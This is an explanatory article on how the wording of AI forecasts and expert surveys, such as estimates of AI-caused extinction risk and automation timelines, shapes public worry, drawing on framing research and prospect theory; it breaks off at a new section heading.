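# How word choice in neutral AI forecasts shapes public alarm and policy response

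## What neutral wording means and how its effects are measured

AI forecasting means estimating how likely particular effects of artificial intelligence are and when they might arrive. Researchers, companies and professional forecasters publish estimates of effects from job losses to human extinction, which journalists, officials and campaigners then pass on in a sentence or two. Psychologists and political scientists who study framing, the effect of presentation on judgment, have found that two accurate descriptions of the same facts can leave readers with different beliefs.

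In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses these figures as a benchmark. A journalist could accurately report either that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of such a catastrophe or that AI researchers, on average, put the chance at about one in six. The mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high answers. For example, five hypothetical researchers answering 1%, 2%, 5%, 13% and 60% would produce the same median and mean.

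Both journalists are reporting a forecast, a statement of how likely an outcome is or when to expect it. A scenario describes one way events could unfold, not necessarily the most likely way. *AI 2027*, a narrative published in 2025 about the following years of AI development, is a scenario. Attaching a likelihood turns a scenario into a forecast. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters rated how likely each of 18 risk scenarios was and, separately, how large its impact would be. The scenarios ranged from economic harm to existential catastrophe. Without a likelihood rating, a detailed account of an AI accident makes no claim about its probability, though readers may well assume one.

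### Three things "neutral" can mean

People who call a text about AI neutral may mean any of three things. One is neutrality of stance, which means the writer takes no side. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used the word this way in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, choosing explanatory articles that argued neither for nor against AI.

A neutral tone means unemotional language. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) wanted neutral headlines for their experiment in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, so they had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the New York Times. The rewritten headlines all shared this style, though some were about the end of humanity and others were about biased software.

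Neutrality of effect is much harder to achieve. It requires readers to form the same belief whichever of several equivalent wordings they read. The idea comes from rational choice theory, where Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called it invariance, the principle that redescribing a choice should not change what people prefer. For a forecast, this means readers should be equally concerned whether they see "a 5% chance of catastrophe" or "a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe."

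Wording can be neutral in stance and tone but not in effect. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman showed this in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, using a nationally representative survey of 3,510 US adults. Some respondents read that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital to get adequate care in an emergency, while others read that 20% live too far away. Neither sentence is partisan or lurid, but on seven-point scales, readers of the 20% version rated the problem 0.45 points more serious and reported 0.35 points more anger. They also reported 0.26 points more worry, though that difference could be due to chance. When the researchers pooled this issue with three others, the gaps were 0.47 points for worry and 0.67 for anger.

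Loaded vocabulary does not seem to explain the result. The texts on two of the four issues, plastic debris in fish and unsafe drinking water, used the word "contaminated", but the fish text produced the largest overall gap and the water text the smallest.

None of this research was about AI. There is some reason to expect the pattern to carry over, because almost any political issue involves quantities that a writer can state in more than one equivalent way, as the reference entry *Equivalence and emphasis frames* points out. But the effect more than doubled in size between drinking water and fish, so a figure for hospitals is not a reliable estimate for AI.

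### Equivalency and emphasis

The hospital sentences are an example of equivalency framing, which states the same fact in different but logically equivalent words. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes this from emphasis framing, in which a speaker emphasises different relevant considerations. The best-known equivalency experiment is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, which describes the same programmes in terms of either lives saved or deaths. The 5% and 95% sentences above would work as an AI version.

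Hoes and Gilardi's headlines are an AI example of emphasis framing. Each group read about only one subject: existential threats, immediate harms such as bias, or benefits. All three subjects are legitimate, but the headlines are not logically equivalent. The median and the mean in Grace's survey also differ in emphasis, even though they summarize the same responses, because a reader who knows only the median cannot work out the mean.

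Equivalence is easier to establish for numbers than for words. Druckman cites American polls from the 1970s in which 44 to 48% of respondents would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while about 22% would "forbid" it. Most people would probably accept that the two wordings mean the same thing, but a critic could dispute that judgment about English.

Readers who change their minds after seeing an emphasis frame may be responding sensibly to new information. Equivalency frames present the same facts in different words, so the facts cannot explain why readers of different versions respond differently. Equivalency experiments are scarce, making up only 10% of the 372 political framing experiments in a review cited by Sahn and colleagues.

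### How a framing experiment works

A survey experiment assigns each respondent to a text at random. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of governance researchers, explains that differences between the groups' answers then reflect the different texts plus some random noise. Comparing people who chose their own articles would reveal little about the articles' effects, since anxious people may seek out alarming ones.

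A control group provides a baseline. Hoes and Gilardi showed theirs no headlines, so they could tell which way each set of headlines moved people. Sahn and colleagues compared only a positive version and a negative version. They found a difference between the two, but their design cannot show whether "20% too far" alarmed people or "80% close enough" reassured them, which matters to anyone trying to avoid both panic and complacency.

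Most careful experimenters now also preregister, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data so that they cannot pick whichever results look good afterward. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across three experiments. Even if headlines had no effect, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would yield three or four false positives on average, so the researchers also report results adjusted for the number of tests. In their final experiment, existential headlines seemed to increase people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms (p = 0.02), but the adjusted p-value was 0.22, which is almost no evidence of an effect.

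Even a real difference may be tiny, and an effect size expresses how large it is. In the pooled results from Sahn and colleagues, readers of the positive versions averaged 3.45 on the worry scale and readers of the negative versions averaged 3.92, a gap of 0.47. Answers within each group had a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically fall from the average) of about 1.8, which is large compared with the gap. Dividing 0.47 by 1.8 gives an effect size of 0.26, known as Cohen's d. If you draw one reader at random from each group, and the answers roughly follow a bell curve, the reader of the negative version will be more worried about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect. This shift is small, but it could still matter across a whole electorate.

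Many experiments question people both before and after they read. Measuring each person's starting point removes a lot of noise, so fewer respondents are needed. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites earlier work that puts the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations at about 1,000 respondents with an after-only design and 200 to 600 with a before-and-after design. But people may stick to their first answer to be consistent. They may also guess the study's purpose and say what they think the researchers want to hear, known as a demand effect.

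These concerns are fairly modest for randomised experiments. Jordan and colleagues ran six classic experiments both ways with 13,163 US adults and found that asking beforehand shrank the measured effects slightly. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, told some participants what the study was for and found that the treatment effects did not change. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) induced demand in 11 standard tasks for *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* and found bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which is small but still half the size of the worry effect just described.

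A before-and-after study with no comparison group provides much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Hou and colleagues used both designs. In their randomised comparison, people read passages that described AI in human terms ("how they think") or edited versions that did not ("the mechanisms behind them"). The pooled data supported "no difference" on 12 of 13 outcomes. To check that reading could shift opinions at all, the researchers also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks. Those readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but the researchers compared them only with their own earlier answers. The questions about safety testing also changed between the two surveys, which could account for some of the drop in confidence. The same change does not bias the randomised comparison, because it applied to both groups.

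Kestin and Soares had no comparison group either. They polled the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction and then took questions. Among the 89 people who answered both polls, the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard such a talk may feel social pressure to give higher numbers. Their result, too, can be summarized accurately in two ways. The median rose 20 points because the answer options were broad ranges and it moved from one range to the next, but the mean rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

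### From reading to acting

Experimenters measure several outcomes that can be thought of as a chain. First, the reader infers how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. Next comes risk perception, the reader's own view of how likely and how serious the danger is. Worry, support for a policy and action follow. A reader can understand that a forecaster means 5%, believe the probability is 1%, feel anxious anyway, oppose regulation and do nothing.

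A change at one point in the chain may not carry over to the next. Sahn and colleagues found that their negative wording had its largest effect on anger and a much smaller one (0.28 points) on how much priority people thought government should give the problem. Other respondents read the same problem statements followed by a policy proposal, which was described as either increasing the good outcome or reducing the bad one. Support for the proposal was practically identical in both versions.

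Health research shows a similar weakening of effects between perceived risk and behaviour. Parsons, Newby and French (2018), in *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, pooled randomised trials of vaccination messages. The messages slightly raised people's sense of risk (d = 0.16), but their effects on intention to vaccinate (d = 0.14) and actual vaccination (d = 0.04) were indistinguishable from zero. The trials were few and often of poor quality, so these estimates are imprecise. An earlier review by Sheeran and colleagues covered many health behaviours but included only trials that had changed people's sense of risk. It found effects of 0.31 on intention and 0.23 on behaviour. Feeling at risk seems to lead people to act, but many messages fail to make people feel at risk.

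The same message can even move two outcomes in opposite directions. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 climate interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. "Doom and gloom" messages raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but appeared to reduce the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for real trees. Fatigue may partly explain this, since the interventions that reduced tree planting also took longest to complete, but some of the negative effects remained after an adjustment for time.

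### When an accurate forecast misleads

A forecast misleads when it gives readers the wrong idea of what the forecaster believes. If a forecaster thinks some catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, a reader who thinks the forecaster said 20% has been misled towards alarm, and one who thinks the forecaster sees no real danger has been misled towards complacency. Both can happen even when every word in the forecast is true and the forecaster didn't intend to mislead anyone.

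Readers who respond differently to two logically equivalent wordings aren't necessarily being careless. Writers tend to describe things that are going well in positive terms and things that are going badly in negative ones, so readers can learn something from the choice of wording. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) argues that two frames are fully equivalent only if readers can infer nothing relevant to their own decision from which one the speaker chose. "5% chance of catastrophe" and "95% chance of avoiding it" may not meet that standard, because readers can infer from the first that the danger is higher than they might have assumed and from the second that it is lower. Sahn and colleagues note that the baselines implied by two opposite frames cannot both be true.

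On this definition, a text can frighten readers without misleading them. If a forecaster believes that catastrophe is more likely than not, a reader who grasps this and is frightened has understood the forecast correctly. If the forecaster is wrong about the world, the fault is in the forecast rather than its wording. To detect a misleading text, researchers would have to ask readers what probability they think the forecaster had in mind. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all asked people for their own views of AI instead.

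## How the question put to experts changes the forecast

Wording affects a forecast before anyone writes about it, because experts' answers depend partly on how a question is put. Much of the evidence comes from Grace's 2023 survey and earlier rounds in the same series, which began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Randomly chosen groups saw different versions of several questions. AI has changed so much since they answered in October 2023 that the forecast dates are mainly of historical interest, but the gaps between answers to different versions still matter to anyone who quotes a survey.

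### Every task or every occupation

One group of respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group forecast "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates ought to be close.

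Earlier rounds found even larger gaps than this 69-year one. In 2022 the gap was 104 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 respondents to the 2016 round put full automation of labor 122 years away, about 77 years later than machines doing every task. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the tasks date moved 13 years earlier. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the 2023 forecast by about five times as much.

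In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw answers and found the gap there too. The median answer was a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 40 years, but only a 10% chance that they could do every occupation, even within 50 years.

This comparison is not a clean test of equivalency framing. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group first forecast four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Considering these jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap.

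Sometimes the definitions really are different, but a headline hides the difference. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of current human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. It is reasonable to expect the last few tasks to take longer, but a journalist could write "almost all human tasks" for either figure, and readers couldn't tell which one was meant.

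### Naming a year or naming a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the format of the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the probability of each milestone within fixed periods, which for the tasks question were 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Either format can express the same forecast, such as a 50% chance within 20 years.

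Even so, the formats produced very different forecasts. For machines doing every task, the 50% point was 34 years away when experts were given years and asked for probabilities, and 17 years away when they were given probabilities and asked for years. Adamczewski's raw medians conflict in the same way. People asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 20 years, but people asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally. The published date of 2047 therefore combines forecasts of roughly 2040 and 2057.

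A more recent survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), seems at first to contradict this. It asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel from a point of view, and found no significant difference in median forecasts between the question formats (p = .882).

The raw answers still diverge for the most distant dates. Researchers who gave probabilities put the chance at 1% in 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Those who gave years chose 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The two formats therefore differ by 20 percentage points for 2100. The gap is wider among the public, who put the chance at 60% by 2100 when giving probabilities but chose 2075 for a 90% chance when giving years.

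One likely cause is that people asked to name years could not answer "never". When Dreksler and colleagues asked about that possibility separately, researchers gave it a median chance of 10% and a mean of 29%. Anyone who gives "never" more than a 10% chance cannot truthfully name a year when the probability will reach 90%. They have to name one anyway, so the forecast looks more confident than they are.

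### Four questions about extinction

The 5% median for human extinction quoted earlier came from one of three wordings, each given to a separate random group. Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth question, in which they were to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
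|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The median and mean are both higher in the second row, which is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction by any route. The difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 round had the same pattern. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to believe.

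The doubled median makes the difference look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few people change their answers. Across the three extinction wordings, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more ranged only from 41.2% to 51.4%.

The mean answer to the fourth question was 9%, little more than half the mean for the first wording. This is unexpected, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and the question assumes very advanced AI, both of which should raise the number. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered it.

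Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects more broadly that asking about extinction in this way itself promotes worry about it. Comparing the four questions cannot test this objection, because all of them mention extinction. Researchers would need to ask some people an open question about AI's effects and see how many bring up extinction on their own.

### Percentages and odds

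The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among the public. It surveyed 912 college graduates alongside a 2022 tournament on long-run risks. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" and gave them ten examples of probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The median estimate for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, a drop by a factor of 750,000 according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, a drop by a factor of 600,000.

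The follow-up switched from percentages to odds and also gave examples as low as one in ten million, which encourage small answers. The lower numbers therefore can't be attributed to the odds format alone. Testing percentages with the same examples, and odds without them, would separate the two effects.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked because most people have little practice putting numbers on them. Someone may feel that extinction is possible but very unlikely without knowing whether they mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. On a percentage scale, those two answers are less than one point apart, and a person who sticks to whole numbers can only choose 0% or 1%. In odds, each tenfold step adds a zero. A shift of one percentage point barely changes an estimate of 50%, but it makes an estimate of 0.0001% about ten thousand times larger.

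Experts may be less affected by how a question is put. An institute employee, commenting under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, guessed that most of the tournament's experts already had views and that its superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) were more fluent in probability. That guess sounds plausible. The experts' median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3%, and even a hundredfold reduction would leave it at 0.03%.

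Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her respondents' 5% does not stand for a tiny number. A researcher who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which is even harder to explain as an attempt to express one in a million. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, though worried people are probably also more likely to think about the subject. Grace adds that, to her knowledge, the odds effect has appeared only once. These are good reasons to think that respondents meant what they typed, but they do not rule out that the percentage format helped produce the 5%.

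### Quoting "the median expert"

A writer who reports that "the median expert expects human-level AI by 2047" has chosen one question, one definition and one method of calculation, perhaps without noticing. Grace and colleagues got 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves and finding the year when the average reached 50%, so it is not the median expert's answer. Adamczewski pooled tasks with occupations and used medians instead, which gave 2073. He has very low confidence that medians are an improvement, so 2073 is not clearly the correct answer either.

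Writers seem to quote the tasks date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the tasks date and one gave both. The sample is small, but readers of those six works were not told about the occupations date, which was 69 years later.

Grace ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 she described its results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures appear to be the latest that AI Impacts has published from the series. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has newer figures from a different panel, but it uses another definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human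 labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The institute also asked the experts to assume that this happens and give a year, and the median answer was 2050. For a forecaster who says 80% and treats 2050 as the midpoint, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%.

A forecast from the same panel changed meaning when the institute reported it without the original question. The institute had asked experts what share of panelists would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched each of several scenarios. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance. But an expert would also have answered 23% if they were certain that the evidence would be ambiguous and that 23% of panelists would call progress rapid. The institute restored the original wording after critics objected, according to a comment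 under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement.

A yes-or-no format hides small probabilities. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedish adults whether AI would lead to various outcomes. Of these, 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, while only 28.4% expected machines that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Somebody who sees a 10% chance of uncontrollable AI would presumably answer "no", so the 33.9% measures how many people expect it and gives little information about how likely they think it is.

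The forecast also depends on who answers. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part in 2023, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that those with over 1,000 citations participated at 69% of the base rate. A low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong, and an influx of worried researchers is unlikely to explain the survey's median extinction estimate of 5%. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. But different groups do give very different answers. Three-quarters of respondents in another survey, whom Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* loosely describes as "junior AI professionals", put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, while 38% of those in Grace's survey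 put it at 10% or more.

A writer can report the response rate, what the question asked, and the estimates in two sentences: "In a 2023 survey that 15% of invited AI researchers answered, the median estimate of the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. For a version of the question that asked about losing control of AI, the median estimate was 10%."

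### Is there a true belief to find?

Experts may each have a probability in mind that every question format distorts a little, or they may have only a rough sense of the likelihood and work out a number when asked, using whatever the question supplies. Adamczewski notes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree.

The two extinction wordings used in both 2022 and 2023 produced the same medians each time, 5% and 10%. This could mean that researchers hold settled beliefs or that each wording reliably leads people to construct the same answer, and repeating the survey does not show which.

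Question formats are easier to judge when the right answer is known. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild controlled the information people saw, so that each question had a correct answer. They found that lay people's intuitions could be highly accurate, but accuracy depended strongly on how the question was asked. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as exchange rates. People's accuracy in an early survey correlated with their accuracy in a later one at .58 when they gave values for fixed probabilities, and at .26 when they gave probabilities for fixed values.

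If that carried over to AI, it would favour the format that gives earlier dates. But a format that measures forecasting skill more consistently may still produce the wrong date. Some people using the fixed-probability format also gave incoherent answers, with values that fell as the probability rose.

On all four of Grace's questions, at least half the respondents gave 5% or more to extinction or a comparably bad outcome, so AI researchers do not dismiss the danger. The exact numbers are much less reliable than this general finding. Comparing survey rounds that used the same wording helps somewhat, because any bias in the wording should affect both. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for tasks and occupations both moved earlier, but the date for tasks moved by 13 years and the date for occupations by 48.

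## Gain and loss wording

"A 10% chance that people lose control of AI" is a loss frame, because it states the outcome as something lost. The equivalent gain frame is "a 90% chance that people keep control of AI". Psychologists have compared such wordings for more than forty years, mostly in questions about disease, medical treatment and money.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked university students to imagine that the US is preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. Each student chose between a programme with a certain result and one that was a gamble. One group of 152 read about lives saved and another of 155 read about lives lost.

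| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two sure options are the same, and so are the two gambles. Every option leaves 200 survivors on average. Yet support for the sure option was 50 percentage points lower among students who read about deaths. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half the students would have chosen differently if they had read the other version.

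### Working through prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra unit matters less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the theory by having 25 graduate students choose between monetary gambles and sure amounts. Using the median estimates, the value of an outcome x is:

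- for gains, v(x) = x^0.88
- for losses, v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

In the "saved" version, the reference point is that all 600 people die. Saving 200 for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. Saving 600 is worth about 278, so a one-third chance of saving them is worth about 93, less than the sure option.

In the "die" version, the reference point is that nobody dies. The certain death of 400 people is worth −2.25 × 400^0.88, or about −439. The death of 600 is worth about −627, and a two-thirds chance of that is worth about −418, so the gamble is the less bad option.

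The exponent produces this reversal. Because it is below 1, saving 600 people is worth only 2.6 times as much as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving everyone is worth less than saving 200 for certain. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than equal gains. It multiplies both options in the "die" version and neither in the "saved" version, so removing it would not change either choice, although writers often credit it with the framing effect. Loss aversion matters when a single gamble mixes gains and losses. The graduate students, for example, would accept an even chance of winning or losing only if the possible gain was about twice the possible loss.

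In prospect theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. With the 1992 estimates, a one-third chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.34, but a two-thirds chance of a loss has a weight of only 0.56. This raises the value of the gamble in the "die" version to about −353 and makes it even more attractive. The estimates come from choices about a few hundred dollars at most, so the calculation is only an illustration when applied to lives.

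### How large the effect is

The disease problem has replicated very well. Kühberger's *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) gives an effect size of d = 0.31 from a 1998 meta-analysis of over 100 studies, and 0.52 from a 2018 update that corrected for unpublished results. The Many Labs project, which pooled all its results regardless of outcome, found 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61.

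But the shift is usually smaller than in 1981. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63% of people chose the sure option when it was worded as a gain and 41% when worded as a loss, a gap of 22 points. Having seen the disease problem before does not seem to reduce the effect. It made no difference in *Online panels in social science research*, where about a quarter of the workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had already seen the problem.

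In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave 1,697 US adults four problems of this kind, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, 24% chose the gamble in the gain version. That share doubled to 48% in the loss version, though a slim majority still preferred the sure option.

### Three effects that are easy to confuse

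The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a sure option and a gamble. Researchers have also found that gain and loss wording affects how people rate a single thing, and they have tested whether it persuades people to act. The effects differ greatly in size.

| Effect | What readers do | Example | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice framing | Choose between a sure option and a gamble | "200 will be saved" or "400 will die" | About d = 0.6 |
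| Attribute framing | Judge one thing | "85% survive" or "15% die" | Often clear, but no overall estimate |
| Gain or loss appeal | Decide whether to follow advice | "If you quit, you gain..." or "If you smoke, you lose..." | About d = 0.1 |

"90% safe" and "10% fail" are attribute frames, and people usually rate something more highly when they read the positive version. The shift can be large even when the percentage is far from 50%. *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* reports an experiment in which people choosing between two drugs read a replication rate, which is how often scientific findings hold up when repeated. When the rate was 92%, support for one of the drugs was 93% under positive wording and 42% under negative wording. The wording made no significant difference when the rate was 8%. Only about 50 people read each version,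 so these percentages are rough.

Wording that improves people's opinion of something may not change their decisions about it. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis of 25 studies of food labels and descriptions, in which positive wording improved people's attitudes considerably (d = 0.82) but hardly changed what they intended to do (d = 0.05).

Gain and loss appeals tell people what will happen if they do or don't follow some advice. *Concrete Messages Increase Healthy Eating Preferences* contrasts two American anti-smoking campaigns. The American Cancer Society described how circulation and lung function improve after quitting, while the Centers for Disease Control showed former smokers who had lost their jawbones or their ability to speak. As in many such campaigns, the two messages do not state equivalent facts.

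Health researchers have tested gain and loss appeals extensively and found little difference on average. Kühberger puts the effect on persuasion in earlier meta-analyses at about d = 0.10. *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes*, a meta-analysis of messages to inactive adults, found differences of 0.10 for intention to exercise and 0.15 for actual exercise, neither statistically significant. Gain messages did better in its general-population subgroup (0.39 for behaviour), but that result comes from eight studies and needs confirmation.

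*Effects of Message Framing on Cancer Prevention and Detection Behaviors* (Ainiwaer, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pooled 24 randomised trials, with similar results. As Kühberger summarises them, loss messages somewhat increased cancer detection behaviours in the short run, but framing did not change attitudes or intentions.

The disease problem therefore does not prove that warning people about losses will persuade them. The 0.6 in the table is for choices between two given options, and the best estimate for persuasion is about a sixth as large. Neither figure applies to fear appeals or to articles stressing AI's risks or benefits, because these usually change the content as well as the wording.

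### What readers learn from the choice of wording

As noted earlier, Sher and McKenzie object that equivalent frames may still carry different information because speakers do not choose them at random. In one experiment, they gave people a full cup of water and an empty cup and asked them to pour half the water into the empty one. When then asked for "a half-empty cup", people were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full. Both cups held the same amount, but "half-empty" suggested a drop from a reference point.

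*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that isolates these inferences. Some people read that a basketball player "made 40% of shots" and others that he "missed 60%". Readers of the "made" version tended to think that typical players scored less often. The researchers then gave these guesses about typical players to a new group, along with a complete description of the player's record. The new group had not seen a one-sided frame, but those who received guesses from "made" readers still valued the player more highly, so the inference alone was enough to reproduce the framing effect.

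Knowing the subject reduced the effect of framing. Basketball experts, who presumably had a good idea of a normal scoring rate, were much less affected by framing when the subject was basketball, but they were as susceptible as anyone else to the framing of a medical treatment.

The effect of gain and loss wording also depends on trust in the speaker. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 people, using wordings such as "90% chance of winning" and "10% chance of losing". The framing effect was consistently smaller when the speaker was a competitor instead of a collaborator. Restricting the speaker's freedom to choose a frame reduced the effect only sometimes. People seem to treat a frame partly as a recommendation and discount it when they have reason to distrust the speaker.

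Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, found a related effect in wording that doesn't involve gains or losses. After reading that girls are "just as good as boys" at maths, some people concluded that boys have more natural skill, presumably because the sentence uses boys as the standard. People who were better at inferring a speaker's beliefs from such sentences were more likely to draw this conclusion, which is evidence against the idea that framing mainly affects careless readers.

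### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

This explanation works less well for the disease problem. As McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, each version presents both programmes in terms of gains or both in terms of losses, so it isn't clear why readers would take the wording as a recommendation of one over the other.

Mandel offers a different explanation. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will die. A reader who reads them this way should prefer the sure option in the "saved" version and may sensibly reject it in the "die" version. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, reports that 64% of participants in a similar problem took the number to mean "at least", and 30% "exactly". The framing effect appeared only among participants with the "at least" reading. It disappeared when he stated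 the sure options in full, for example by adding that 400 people will not be saved.

Later evidence suggests that this explains at most part of the effect. Adding the word "exactly" should remove the ambiguity, and in Mandel's experiment it cut the gap between versions from 32 points to 16, although that reduction could have been due to chance. *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) repeated the test with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong framing effect. DeKay also found an effect when he described every outcome of both options. In that test, 25% of people chose the gamble in the gain version and 35% in the loss version, a gap of 10 points compared with 24 for the standard wording.

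DeKay's most useful result for writers may be that readers' choices depend heavily on which outcomes a text leaves out. Among people who read texts worded only in terms of saving lives or other things, 11% chose the gamble when the text gave the number saved under the sure option and the chance that the gamble would save none. When the text gave the number *not* saved under the sure option and the chance that the gamble would save all, 62% chose it. Both texts were accurate, yet the gap was more than twice as large as the standard framing effect.

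### Are readers making a mistake?
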